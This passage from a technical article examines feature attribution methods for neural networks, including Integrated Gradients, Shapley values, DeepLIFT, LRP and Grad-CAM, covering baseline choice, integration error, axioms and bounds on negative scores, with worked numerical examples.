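With the baseline (1, 0) there is no difference to explain, but the scores still show that two changes cancelled. With (0, 1), x2 gets 0 because it has the same value in the input and the baseline. (A baseline can also reverse the sign of a score.)

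Black pixels also receive no score when the baseline is a black image. Zhuo and Ge show this with a photograph of a Doberman, where the black parts of the dog receive no score and the light background receives some. With a white baseline, white pixels receive no score instead.

Zhuo and Ge write that there is no consensus on the best baseline. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, and baselines designed for one kind of data, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal, and warn that an output near zero is not enough. Someone could make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but the resulting attributions could reflect those changes. For text they use vectors of zeros, which do not correspond to any word, and argue that this works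 because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

Google Cloud's *improving explanations*, a guide to the company's explanation service, suggests starting with the median of the training data as the baseline, then trying random values, and then using the minimum and maximum as two baselines. It also advises users to consider another baseline if the model's outputs for the input and the baseline differ by less than 0.05. This advice is sensible if the baseline is meant to represent missing information, but if the user wants to know why two particular inputs get the same output, the scores should add up to 0.

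The scores also depend on which output is explained. Suppose a model applies a sigmoid to x1 + x2, with zeros as the baseline. For the input (50, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, so x1 scores 0.5. For (100, 100), the probability rises by the same amount, so each input scores only 0.25, although each raises the logit more than before. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute scores for the logit instead of the probability. For a softmax, which depends only on differences between logits, they suggest subtracting each input's average score over all classes from its score for each class. The adjusted scores for a class then sum to the change in its logit minus the average change across all logits.

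### Averages over many baselines

Sometimes no single input represents absence. Lelièvre and Chen explain models that read brain activity, which is rarely flat even at rest. They therefore average the scores over baselines from the dataset, as Expected Gradients does. The averaged scores sum to

f(x) − (average output over the baselines)

The average output over several baselines can differ from the output at the average baseline. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely baselines for the network without biases. Their outputs are 3 and −1, which average 1. Their scores are (3, −3) and (4, 0), which average (3.5, −1.5) and sum to 3 − 1 = 2. If we average the baselines first, we get (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0. The scores are then (4.5, −1.5), which sum to 3 − 0 = 3.

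SHAP scores have the same kind of total, the output minus the average output over the data. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the values of the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish this from drawing whole baselines at random and computing Baseline Shapley for each. Both methods divide the same total if they use the same data distribution, but their scores for individual features can be very different.

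Suppose we estimate the expected outputs from training data in which no other example shares any of the input's exact feature values. Once one feature is known, the input is the only example that matches. Whichever feature comes first then receives the whole difference between the output and the baseline, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. Treating nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how near the values have to be.

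### The gap left by finite steps

Software cannot evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it adds up a finite number of steps. The exact scores satisfy completeness, so any gap between the computed sum and f(x) − f(b) comes from this approximation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the usual sums.

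The simplest version takes the gradient at the end of each of m equal steps. In the example with the bias of −1, it gives these scores.

| Steps | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3.44 | −2.36 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.36 | −2.34 | 1.02 |
| Exact | 3.33 | −2.33 | 1 |

Using one step is the same as gradient times input. Going from 10 to 20 steps doesn't reduce the error, because h1 is inactive along a third of the path but only 30% of the points fall there in both cases.

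Many programs use Gauss–Legendre quadrature instead, which chooses the points and their weights so that m points integrate polynomials up to degree 2m − 1 exactly. Feng and colleagues built a graph neural network with polynomial activation functions so that this exactness would apply. With four blocks, the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree at most 15, so 8 points leave only rounding error. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of five benchmarks. The integration isn't guaranteed to be exact for ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at the kinks. In the example, 8 Gauss–Legendre points give a sum of 1.09.

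The jumps also weaken the error bound that *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) proposes minimising when choosing the points. For a sum that takes the gradient at the start of each step, the bound is half the slope of the gradient times the squared step length, added up over all steps. In the example, the slope of the gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so the bound is 0, but ten steps give 0.6 instead of 1. The bound may work better in large networks, where many small jumps can resemble a smooth curve.

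LayerNorm can make the gap much larger. Suppose we put a LayerNorm with ε = 0.00001 in front of the network without biases and start the path at (0, 0). The output at (2, 1) is 6, but almost all of the rise happens in the first few hundredths of the path, because LayerNorm scales even a very small input up to nearly its normal size. Fifty equal steps give a sum of only 0.64. Fifty Gauss–Legendre points give almost 6, because they lie closer together near the ends of the path.

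The number of steps needed to approximate the integral in integrated gradients (IG) depends on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *XU-RS* (2026) applied IG to a language model with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Lelièvre and Chen used 32 baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 evaluations per input.

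Software defaults use fewer points. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a library for PyTorch models, gives a default of 50 Gauss–Legendre points and a baseline of zeros. Captum reports the gap for each input, which it calls the "convergence delta", only if the user asks for it. Seldon's usage example for its Alibi library also has 50 points. Google Cloud recommends starting at 50 and increasing the number until the gap is acceptable, up to a maximum of 100. It reports the gap as an approximation error and suggests changing the settings if the error exceeds 0.05.

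Paths that are not straight can add another error. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), the path follows assumed causal relations between the features, and the program also has to estimate the path's direction at each point from small differences.

A small gap does not guarantee accurate scores, because errors in different features can cancel. For f = x1² − x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, a single step gives (2, −2). These scores correctly sum to 0, but the true IG scores are (1, −1). Checking whether the individual scores still change as the number of steps increases is safer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) ran this check on a method that integrates in the same way but scores routes through the network instead of inputs. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the gap in the total was already below 1% of the output difference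 at 8 steps, the smallest setting. The study still used 64 steps, after comparing the individual contributions with their values at 512. For the vast majority of images, the lists of highest-scoring routes at 64 and 512 steps overlapped by more than 90%.

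## Which other axioms do the methods satisfy or violate?

IG, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT all satisfy completeness, so researchers have proposed further axioms to distinguish them. Sundararajan and colleagues list all of the following except consistency, which comes from the work on SHAP.

| Axiom | What it requires | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not 0. | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so x must get a score. |
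| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on scores 0. | In f = 3·x1, x2 scores 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. | 2·ReLU(x) and ReLU(2·x) get the same scores. |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f + b·g are a times those for f plus b times those for g. | In the example network, the scores are twice those for h1 minus those for h2. |
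| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they score the same. | In x1·x2 at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, both score the same. |
| Consistency | If adding a feature to any set of the others raises the output of one model at least as much as that of another, the feature scores at least as high in the first model. | At (1, 1), x1 scores at least as high in 2·x1 + x2 as in x1 + x2. |

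### Completeness and sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness implies sensitivity (a). They argue that if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole difference in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that this argument also requires the unchanged features to score 0. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee that, but IG does, because it multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature.

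We can see the gap in the example network without biases. Between the baseline (0, 1) and the input (2, 1), only x1 changes, and the output rises from −1 to 3. Suppose a path first raises x2 to 3, then raises x1 to 2, and finally lowers x2 back to 1. As x1 rises, the output falls by 1.5 while h1 is off and then rises by 1.5 once h1 is on, so x1 gets a score of 0. Although x2 has the same value in the baseline and the input, it gets −2 on the way up and 6 on the way down, for a total of 4. These scores satisfy completeness but violate sensitivity (a). Completeness implies sensitivity (a) if the path is monotone, meaning that no feature moves back.

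Sensitivity (a) does not imply completeness either. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output drops. It satisfies sensitivity (a), but at (2, 1) with a zero baseline it gives 3 − (−1) = 4 to x1 and 3 − 6 = −3 to x2, which sum to 1 when the output is 3. Sarpong and Commey give the raw gradient as an example of sensitivity (a) without completeness, but elsewhere in their survey they say that it violates sensitivity (a). The second statement is correct, because 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero gradient at x = 2.

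Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, can violate sensitivity (a) even without saturation because it blocks negative signals on their way back through a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)). With x1 = 3, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but x2 always scores 0 because the signal that reaches its neuron is negative.

### Do the scores depend on how the network is written?

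Implementation invariance requires networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, even if their weights differ. Training can produce such networks, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for the scores to differ between them. Gradients depend only on the function, so gradient times input and IG satisfy the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues say LRP and DeepLIFT violate it. Sarpong and Commey mark the standard LRP rules and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as satisfying it in one table, but as conditional in another.

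For LRP, the answer depends on the rule. If the inputs are not negative,

ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1)

Passing each input through a ReLU first would make the two sides equal everywhere. At (1, 1), both sides equal 2. The alpha-beta rule here uses a factor of 1 at neurons whose terms all have the same sign. The rules divide the output of 2 as follows.

| Rule | Scores for the left side | Scores for the right side |
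|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1, 1 | 1.20, 0.80 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1, 1 | 0.67, 1.33 |
| Positive-only | 1, 1 | 1.33, 0.67 |

On the right side, the positive-only rule ranks x1 above x2 and the alpha-beta rule ranks x2 above x1, although the function depends on both in the same way.

LRP-0 passes because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, provided that each bias receives its own share of the relevance. The example that Sundararajan and colleagues use against LRP and DeepLIFT contains a bias:

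f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only if x1 is below 1, and both networks return 0 there. At (3, 1) both return 1. Applying the rules with a zero baseline gives these scores.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, bias left out of the division | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
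| LRP-0, bias gets its own share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

So LRP-0 stays invariant here only if the sum of its input scores differs from the output by the bias's share. Dividing that share among the inputs makes the scores add up to the output, but they then depend on where the bias sits in the network.

Other activation functions break implementation invariance even when the bias keeps its share of the score. For example, σ(x) and 1 − σ(−x) are the same sigmoid function, but at x = 1, LRP-0 gives x a score of 0.73 in the first form and −0.27 in the second, where the constant 1 keeps a score of 1.

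Sundararajan and colleagues explain DeepLIFT's failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for slopes between two distant points. Their supporting formula is incorrect, because its intermediate differences cancel and leave both sides equal. Such slopes multiply correctly along a single chain of neurons, but not when a neuron combines several inputs. In g, the average slope between the endpoints is 2/3 for the inner ReLU and 1 for the outer one, so DeepLIFT credits x1 with 2/3 of its change of 3. IG credits x1 with half of that change, because both neurons are active together on only half of the straight line to (3, 1).

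Sundararajan and colleagues are therefore right about DeepLIFT in general and about most LRP rules. Sarpong and Commey's "yes" is correct for LRP-0 in ReLU networks if biases keep their shares of the relevance, and for the Rescale rule if there are no biases and the baseline is zero.

A user may reasonably want to know how this particular network reaches its output, in which case the hidden neurons should matter. But DeepLIFT, which takes them into account, gives x1 a score of −0.5 and x2 a score of 0.5 for the network f − g, even though that network returns 0 for every input.

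### Methods and axioms compared

The table below covers ReLU networks with a zero baseline, at inputs where the gradient exists and no rule divides by zero. In it, the epsilon rule has a negligible stabiliser, LRP-0 gives each bias a separate share, and the alpha-beta rule uses the corrected factor. "No biases" means the method satisfies the axiom only in networks without biases.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry | Consistency |
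|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no biases | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient times input | no biases | no biases | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LRP-0 and epsilon | no biases | no biases | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LRP gamma | no biases | no biases | no | no | no | no | no |
| LRP alpha-beta | no biases | no biases | no | no | no | no | no |
| LRP positive-only | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
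| DeepLIFT, Rescale | yes | yes | no biases | no biases | yes | no biases | no |
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley, single baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Several entries differ from those of Sarpong and Commey, who mark DeepLIFT as satisfying sensitivity (b) and symmetry. DeepLIFT violates sensitivity (b) on the network f − g because it gives the inputs nonzero scores even though the output depends on neither. It also violates symmetry if we replace x2 by x2/3 in both networks. At (3, 3), the two features then have equal values and the function still treats them alike, but their scores are −0.5 and 0.5. More generally, any linear method that violates implementation invariance also violates sensitivity (b), because it gives nonzero scores to the difference between two equivalent networks, which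 is always zero.

Sarpong and Commey also mark LRP as linear, but the positive-only rule is not. At (2, 1) in the example network, it gives (3, 0) for h1 alone and (2, 1) for h2 alone. Linearity would require 2·(3, 0) − (2, 1) = (4, −1) for the whole network, but the rule gives (3, 0). The rule also violates sensitivity (b), as Sarpong and Commey acknowledge some LRP rules do. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) equals x1, so x2 has no effect, but at (1, 1) the rule gives each input 0.5. The rule violates sensitivity (a) at (0, 1) in the example network, where both scores are 0 but the output is −1.

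They leave the symmetry entry blank for the gradient and for gradient times input. But if swapping two features never changes the output, its partial derivatives with respect to them are equal wherever the features have equal values. Both methods therefore satisfy symmetry wherever the gradient exists.

Of these methods, only the Shapley value satisfies consistency. The function 3·x1 − x2 − min(x1, 3·x2) has the same outputs as the example network at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Adding a feature to any set of the others therefore changes the output by the same amount in both models, so consistency requires each feature to have the same score in both. The Shapley value gives (5, −2) for both models, while IG and gradient times input give (6, −3) for the network and (4, −1) for the other function.

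The entries for the Shapley value depend on how absent features are handled. Suppose that f = x1, that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and that their average is 0. If an absent feature takes its expected value given the known ones, knowing either feature is enough to determine f. Each feature then scores 0.5 at (1, 1), which violates sensitivity (b) because f does not depend on x2.

Grad-CAM scores positions in an image. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each map by the class score's average gradient over that map, adds the maps up and sets negative results to 0. In the table, sensitivity, symmetry and consistency for Grad-CAM refer to positions in the feature maps. Suppose the only map has the values 1 and 3, and the class score equals the first value. The gradient is (1, 0), its average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives (0.5, 1.5), so the position that doesn't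 affect the class score gets the larger score. Averaging causes this error. HiResCAM multiplies each position by its own gradient and gives (1, 0). Grad-CAM also violates linearity, although Sarpong and Commey mark it as linear. Linearity requires opposite scores for a function and its negative, and Grad-CAM never returns a negative score.

They also list continuity, which requires that small changes in the input cause small changes in the scores, and mark IG as satisfying it, but IG doesn't always do so in ReLU networks. For max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline, IG gives scores of (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG scores can't change abruptly if the model's gradient doesn't, but a ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly at every kink. The Shapley value gives nearly the same scores at both points.

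### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that fits?

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG by first claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, citing a theorem about cost sharing that Friedman proved in 2004. They then claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy all these axioms.

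Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim does not follow from the theorem and is false. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when someone demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that double back. For x1·x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a path can go once around the square by raising x1, raising x2, lowering x1 and lowering x2, then raise x1 and x2 again in that order. This path gives x1 a score of −1 and x2 a score of 2, and it satisfies all four axioms. No monotone path, or average of monotone paths, gives a negative score for this function, because the function never decreases along such a path.

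Lundstrom and colleagues' repair adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores for functions that never decrease between baseline and input. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are averages of monotone path methods, with weights that do not depend on the model. The paper's definition of a method already includes implementation invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether, without the new axiom, every method that satisfies the rest is an average of path methods whose paths may double back.

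The second claim also failed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes counterexamples that Lerma and Lucas gave in 2021. Symmetry restricts a method only when two features equal each other in the input and also in the baseline. A method for two features could therefore satisfy symmetry by following the straight line in that case, and change x2 before x1 otherwise. At (2, 1) in the example network, it would give (4, −1), while IG gives (6, −3). The original proof doesn't rule out such methods because it considers only an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros.

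Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when someone converts a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model accordingly. This axiom lets us rescale (2, 1) to (1, 1), where symmetry applies. IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove three characterisations of IG that do not assume a single path.

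| What singles out IG | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | a single monotone path; to derive the use of monotone paths, also completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity |
| Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to the inputs | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance |
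| Symmetric monotonicity: a feature with a slope at least as large everywhere gets at least as large a score per unit of change, even across features and models | completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b); for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that does not need derivatives |
| A fixed way of dividing products of powers of the inputs | scores of Taylor approximations converge to those of the function; smooth (analytic) functions only |

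Each row includes an assumption that the Shapley value does not satisfy. The function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (2, 1). IG divides this increase in proportion to the inputs, giving (2/3, 1/3), while the Shapley value divides it equally, giving (1/2, 1/2). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that proportionality seems more natural for investors who share a return than for features of a model, and that whether it fits depends on the application.

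The Shapley value has its own uniqueness theorem, which rests on efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The proof starts with games in which a fixed group earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise, so members must get equal shares and everyone else must get 0. Every other game is a weighted sum of these, so linearity determines the rest. The two theorems do not contradict each other because Shapley's axioms concern only the outputs for sets of present features. In the last example, x1 alone and x2 alone both leave the output at 0, so they are interchangeable and must get equal scores. IG also uses the outputs between the baseline and the input, where the sizes of the inputs matter. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

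### Are the axioms too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, criticise the axioms for restricting methods too much. They consider completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity. For a model with two continuous derivatives, they show that any method with these properties gives

scores for f = (gradient at x0)·(x − baseline) + scores for the remainder

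where the products are taken feature by feature, x0 is any chosen point, and the remainder is what the linear approximation at x0 leaves out. On inputs between 0 and 1, they bound the size of the remainder's scores by L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M measures the greatest curvature of the model, and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. They conclude that all such methods resemble gradient times input and may share its weaknesses.

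The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. For x1·x2, d is 2 and M is 1, so the bound equals L. The model f = x1 never exceeds 1 and gives x1 a score of 1 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, so L is at least 1 there. The bound therefore allows the remainder's scores to be as large as the model's largest output.

The bound does not cover IG either, because IG has no finite L. The output of the model 0.01·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slopes in x1 and x2 are 10 and −10 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG gives scores of (10, −10). The single-baseline Shapley value has a finite L because it uses only a few outputs of the model.

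Taimeskhanov and Garreau make a stronger point about requiring completeness without a baseline, which they say leads to a contradiction. A constant model f = 1 depends on no feature, so sensitivity (b) gives every feature a score of 0, but scores that sum to the output would have to sum to 1. (Weak dependence, the axiom that Srinivas and Fleuret studied, conflicts with completeness in a similar way.)

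Their alternative keeps only linearity and a continuity condition. The user first chooses how to score the simplest models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous model, so their scores determine the scores for all others. The resulting score is always a weighted integral of the model's outputs. For a ReLU network, if the integral's weights are non-negative, the score reduces to a weighted sum of the outputs at one central point in each linear region.

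For two features between 0 and 1, one choice of weights gives x1 a score equal to the average output over all values of x2, with x1 held at its actual value, and scores x2 the same way. This is the partial dependence plot, an older method. In the example network at (1, 0.5), half the usual input, the output is 1.5 and IG gives (3, −1.5). The partial dependence scores are (1.5, 0.125), which sum to 1.625, and the score of x2 is positive even though raising x2 lowers the output. For f = x1, x2 would score 0.5 even though it has no effect on the output. These scores are average outputs, so they don't measure how much each feature contributed. The approach makes the choice of weights explicit, but the user still has to make that choice, and the continuity condition excludes IG.

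### Dividing the terms of a Taylor expansion

We can also compare methods by how they divide a product of features. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of terms, such as x1³, which involves one feature, and x1²·x2, an interaction between two, so a linear method is largely determined by how it scores each term. With a zero baseline, x1²·x2 equals 4 at (2, 1).

| Method | Scores | How the method divides the value of a term |
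|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8, 4 | each feature gets the value times its exponent |
| IG | 2.67, 1.33 | in proportion to the exponents |
| Shapley | 2, 2 | equally among the features in the term |
| Occlusion | 4, 4 | each feature in the term gets the whole value |

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends this kind of comparison to fourteen methods by writing their scores as weighted sums of the effects of single features and of interactions between features. In this form, the methods differ mainly in their weights. The paper also proposes principles for dividing these effects fairly among the features.

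In these terms, completeness means that a method distributes the value of every term exactly once, and sensitivity (b) means that no feature gets any of the value of a term it doesn't appear in. Neither determines how the features within a term should share its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider equal shares naive for a term like x1¹⁰⁰·x2, where IG gives x1 100/101 of the value. But removing either feature would make the term 0, which is a reason to treat them equally.

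ReLU networks have no Taylor expansion at their kinks, and in the example network the zero baseline lies on a kink. For IG, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn address this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, and making the curve sharper and sharper. The IG scores of the smoothed networks approach those of the ReLU network, as long as the straight line from the baseline to the input doesn't run along a kink.

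## What happens to the bounds on scores when some are negative?

If no score is negative and the scores sum to f, each score lies between 0 and f. So does the sum of any subset of them, because the remaining scores sum to at least 0. If we add up the scores one at a time, the running total never falls and never exceeds f. (Here f stands for the output or for its difference from a baseline output, whichever total the method divides.)

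One negative score is enough to break these bounds. In the example network, the scores (6, −3) sum to the output of 3, but x1's score alone is 200% of the output. If we add x1's score first, the running total rises to 6 and then falls to 3. If we add x2's first, it falls to −3 and then rises to 3.

### Positive and negative mass

The positive mass P is the sum of all positive scores, and the negative mass N is the size of the sum of all negative ones. Completeness then means

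P − N = f

Subset sums range from −N, the sum of all the negative scores, to P, the sum of all the positive scores. In the example, P is 6 and N is 3, so the range is −3 to 6. If N is 0, P equals f and the range is again 0 to f.

Completeness fixes the difference between the positive and negative masses but doesn't limit either one. For example, the scores (103, −100) have masses of 103 and 100 and sum to 3. Any limit must come from the model or the attribution method. A feature's Shapley value is an average of changes in the output, so it can't exceed the largest of those changes. An IG score can't exceed the steepest slope along the path times the change in the input, but that limit can be far larger than any output of the model.

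Let P be the sum of the positive scores and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative scores. The ratio (P + N) / |P − N| measures how much the positive and negative scores cancel. Numerical analysts call it the condition number of a sum. It is 1 if all scores have the same sign and 3 for the scores (6, −3). If rounding changes each of these two scores by up to 1%, their sum can change by up to 3%.

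### Percentages, top features and small remainders

Scores expressed as percentages of the output become extreme when the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. At (1.01, 1), the example network returns 0.03 and the scores are 3.03 and −3, or 10,100% and −10,000% of the output. At (1, 1), the output is 0, so the percentages are undefined. At (5, 7), the output is −6 and the scores are 15 and −21, or −250% and 350% of the output, so x1 has a negative percentage although it raises the output.

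Negative scores also change the meaning of a statement such as "the top five features explain 90% of the output". If no score is negative, the other features together account for the remaining 10%, so none of them can matter much. This doesn't follow when some scores are negative. Suppose one feature scores 3, a hundred features score 1 and another hundred score −1. The top feature explains 100% of the total, and the other 200 sum to 0. But the hundred features that score 1 sum to 100, which is 33 times the total, so the top 101 features would "explain" 3,433% of it.

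Programs that save time by skipping neurons with little relevance have the same problem. If all shares are non-negative and sum to 1, skipping a neuron with a relevance of 0.2 removes a total of 0.2 from the input scores. With LRP-0, individual scores can change by much more. At (1, 1.9) in the example network, h1 has a relevance of 0.2 but passes 4 to x1 and −3.8 to x2. Skipping h1 changes the scores from (3, −5.7) to (−1, −1.9). The sum changes only from −2.7 to −2.9, but the score of x1 changes sign. A safe stopping rule has to limit the sum of the absolute values that a neuron could still pass on, which is 7.8 here.

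### When negative scores cannot occur

Path methods cannot give negative scores if the output never falls when an input rises and no input falls along the path. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, every step then multiplies a slope of at least 0 by a change of at least 0. The bounds hold again, with f(x) − f(baseline) as the total. For IG and the Shapley value, no input falls along the path if every input is at or above its baseline value. A ReLU network's output never falls when an input rises if none of its weights are negative, whatever its biases.

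Both conditions matter. The function x1 + x2 never falls when an input rises, but if the baseline is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 1), the scores are (3, −1) because x2 fell from 2 to 1. For images, an all-black baseline prevents such drops because no pixel can be darker than black. But an image classifier's logit usually falls when certain pixels become brighter, so scores can still be negative.

The same reasoning can determine the sign of a single feature's score. In the example network, the slope with respect to x2 is −3, −2, −1 or 0, depending on which neurons are active, so x2's score can't be positive on any path where x2 never falls. The slope with respect to x1 can have either sign, so the sign of x1's score can depend on the path.

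### How the masses grow from layer to layer

LRP divides relevance again at every layer, so its masses can grow with depth. Under the alpha-beta rule, where α = 1 + β, a neuron with relevance R passes on α·R and −β·R, whose absolute values add up to (1 + 2β)·|R|. Amounts from different neurons may cancel when they reach the same input, but combining them can't increase the total absolute value. The absolute mass P + N therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2β per layer, which is 3 for β = 1.

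A small change to the example shows that the masses can grow this fast. We replace h2 with a second copy of h1 that has its own two inputs, also 2 and 1. The output is still 3, and with β = 1 the hidden neurons get 6 and −3. The four inputs get 12, −6, −6 and 3, so the absolute mass goes from 3 to 9 to 27. The positive and negative masses at the inputs are 15 and 12, compared with 10 and 7 for the original network under the corrected rule.

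Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove limits for a network with n layers. They start the backward pass with a relevance of 1, so their limits are multiples of the explained output. If β is 0, all scores lie between 0 and 1. If β is positive,

P ≤ 2^(n−1)·(1 + β)^n

N ≤ 2^(n−1)·β·(1 + β)^(n−1)

The range from the lowest possible score to the highest is then at most 2^(n−1)·(1 + 2β)·(1 + β)^(n−1).

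This is looser than it needs to be. The proof in the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* shows that a layer turns masses of P and N into at most

(1 + β)·P + β·N and β·P + (1 + β)·N

These two limits sum to (1 + 2β)·(P + N), so the range after n layers is at most (1 + 2β)^n. The published formula is larger because its proof overestimates at every layer. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches 2^(n−1), although the range at β = 0 is only 1.

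| Layers | Published limit for β = 1 | (1 + 2β)^n for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 16 | 3.2 billion | 43 million |
| 50 | 9.5·10^29 | 7.2·10^23 |

Binder and colleagues emphasise that their bounds for the alpha-beta rule do not depend on the size of the network's weights, while the corresponding bound for the gradient does. This is true for scores measured relative to the starting relevance. But the backward pass usually starts with the logit, so the scores themselves also scale with the logit, which depends on the weights.

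For LRP-0, the growth factor at a neuron is the sum of the absolute values of its terms divided by the absolute value of their sum. In the example at (2, 1), it is 9/3 = 3 at the output, 5/3 at h1 and 1 at h2. The factor has no upper limit, and at (1.01, 1), where the terms at the output are 2.04 and −2.01, it is 135. But in a ReLU network without biases, a small denominator need not make the scores large. In the example, the gradient stays at (3, −3) as the output approaches 0, so only the ratio of the scores to the output grows without limit.

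### What the gamma rule needs

The gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. For a neuron whose positive terms sum to p and whose negative terms sum to −q, its denominator is (1 + γ)·p − q. This can be close to 0 even if γ is large. To prevent that, Binder and colleagues require γ > 1 and

q < √γ·p

in every neuron that has positive terms. The positive terms then receive at most (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ) times the neuron's relevance, and the negative terms at most 1/(√γ − 1) times its size. For γ = 100, the condition allows the negative terms to be up to ten times as large as the positive ones, and the two limits are 1.11 and 0.11. The absolute mass therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.22 per layer, or about 24 over 16 layers. The published formula gives a range of about 190,000, again because of rounding up at every layer.

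Whether the condition holds depends on the input as well as on γ. At (5, 7), the output neuron of the example has terms of 6 and −12, so γ must be greater than 4. Even then, the condition limits the size of the relevance but does not ensure that its sign is correct. With γ = 9, the denominator is 60 − 12 = 48 while the output is −6, so neuron h1 gets a relevance of −7.5 even though it raises the output.

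### How much the scores vary in practice

Binder and colleagues derived their limits to find out how many heatmaps one has to average. Users sometimes compute a heatmap for many copies of an image, each with slightly different colours or added noise, and take the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees that a pixel's mean score is within t of its expected value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of copies is at least

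(range)²·ln(2/δ) / (2·t²)

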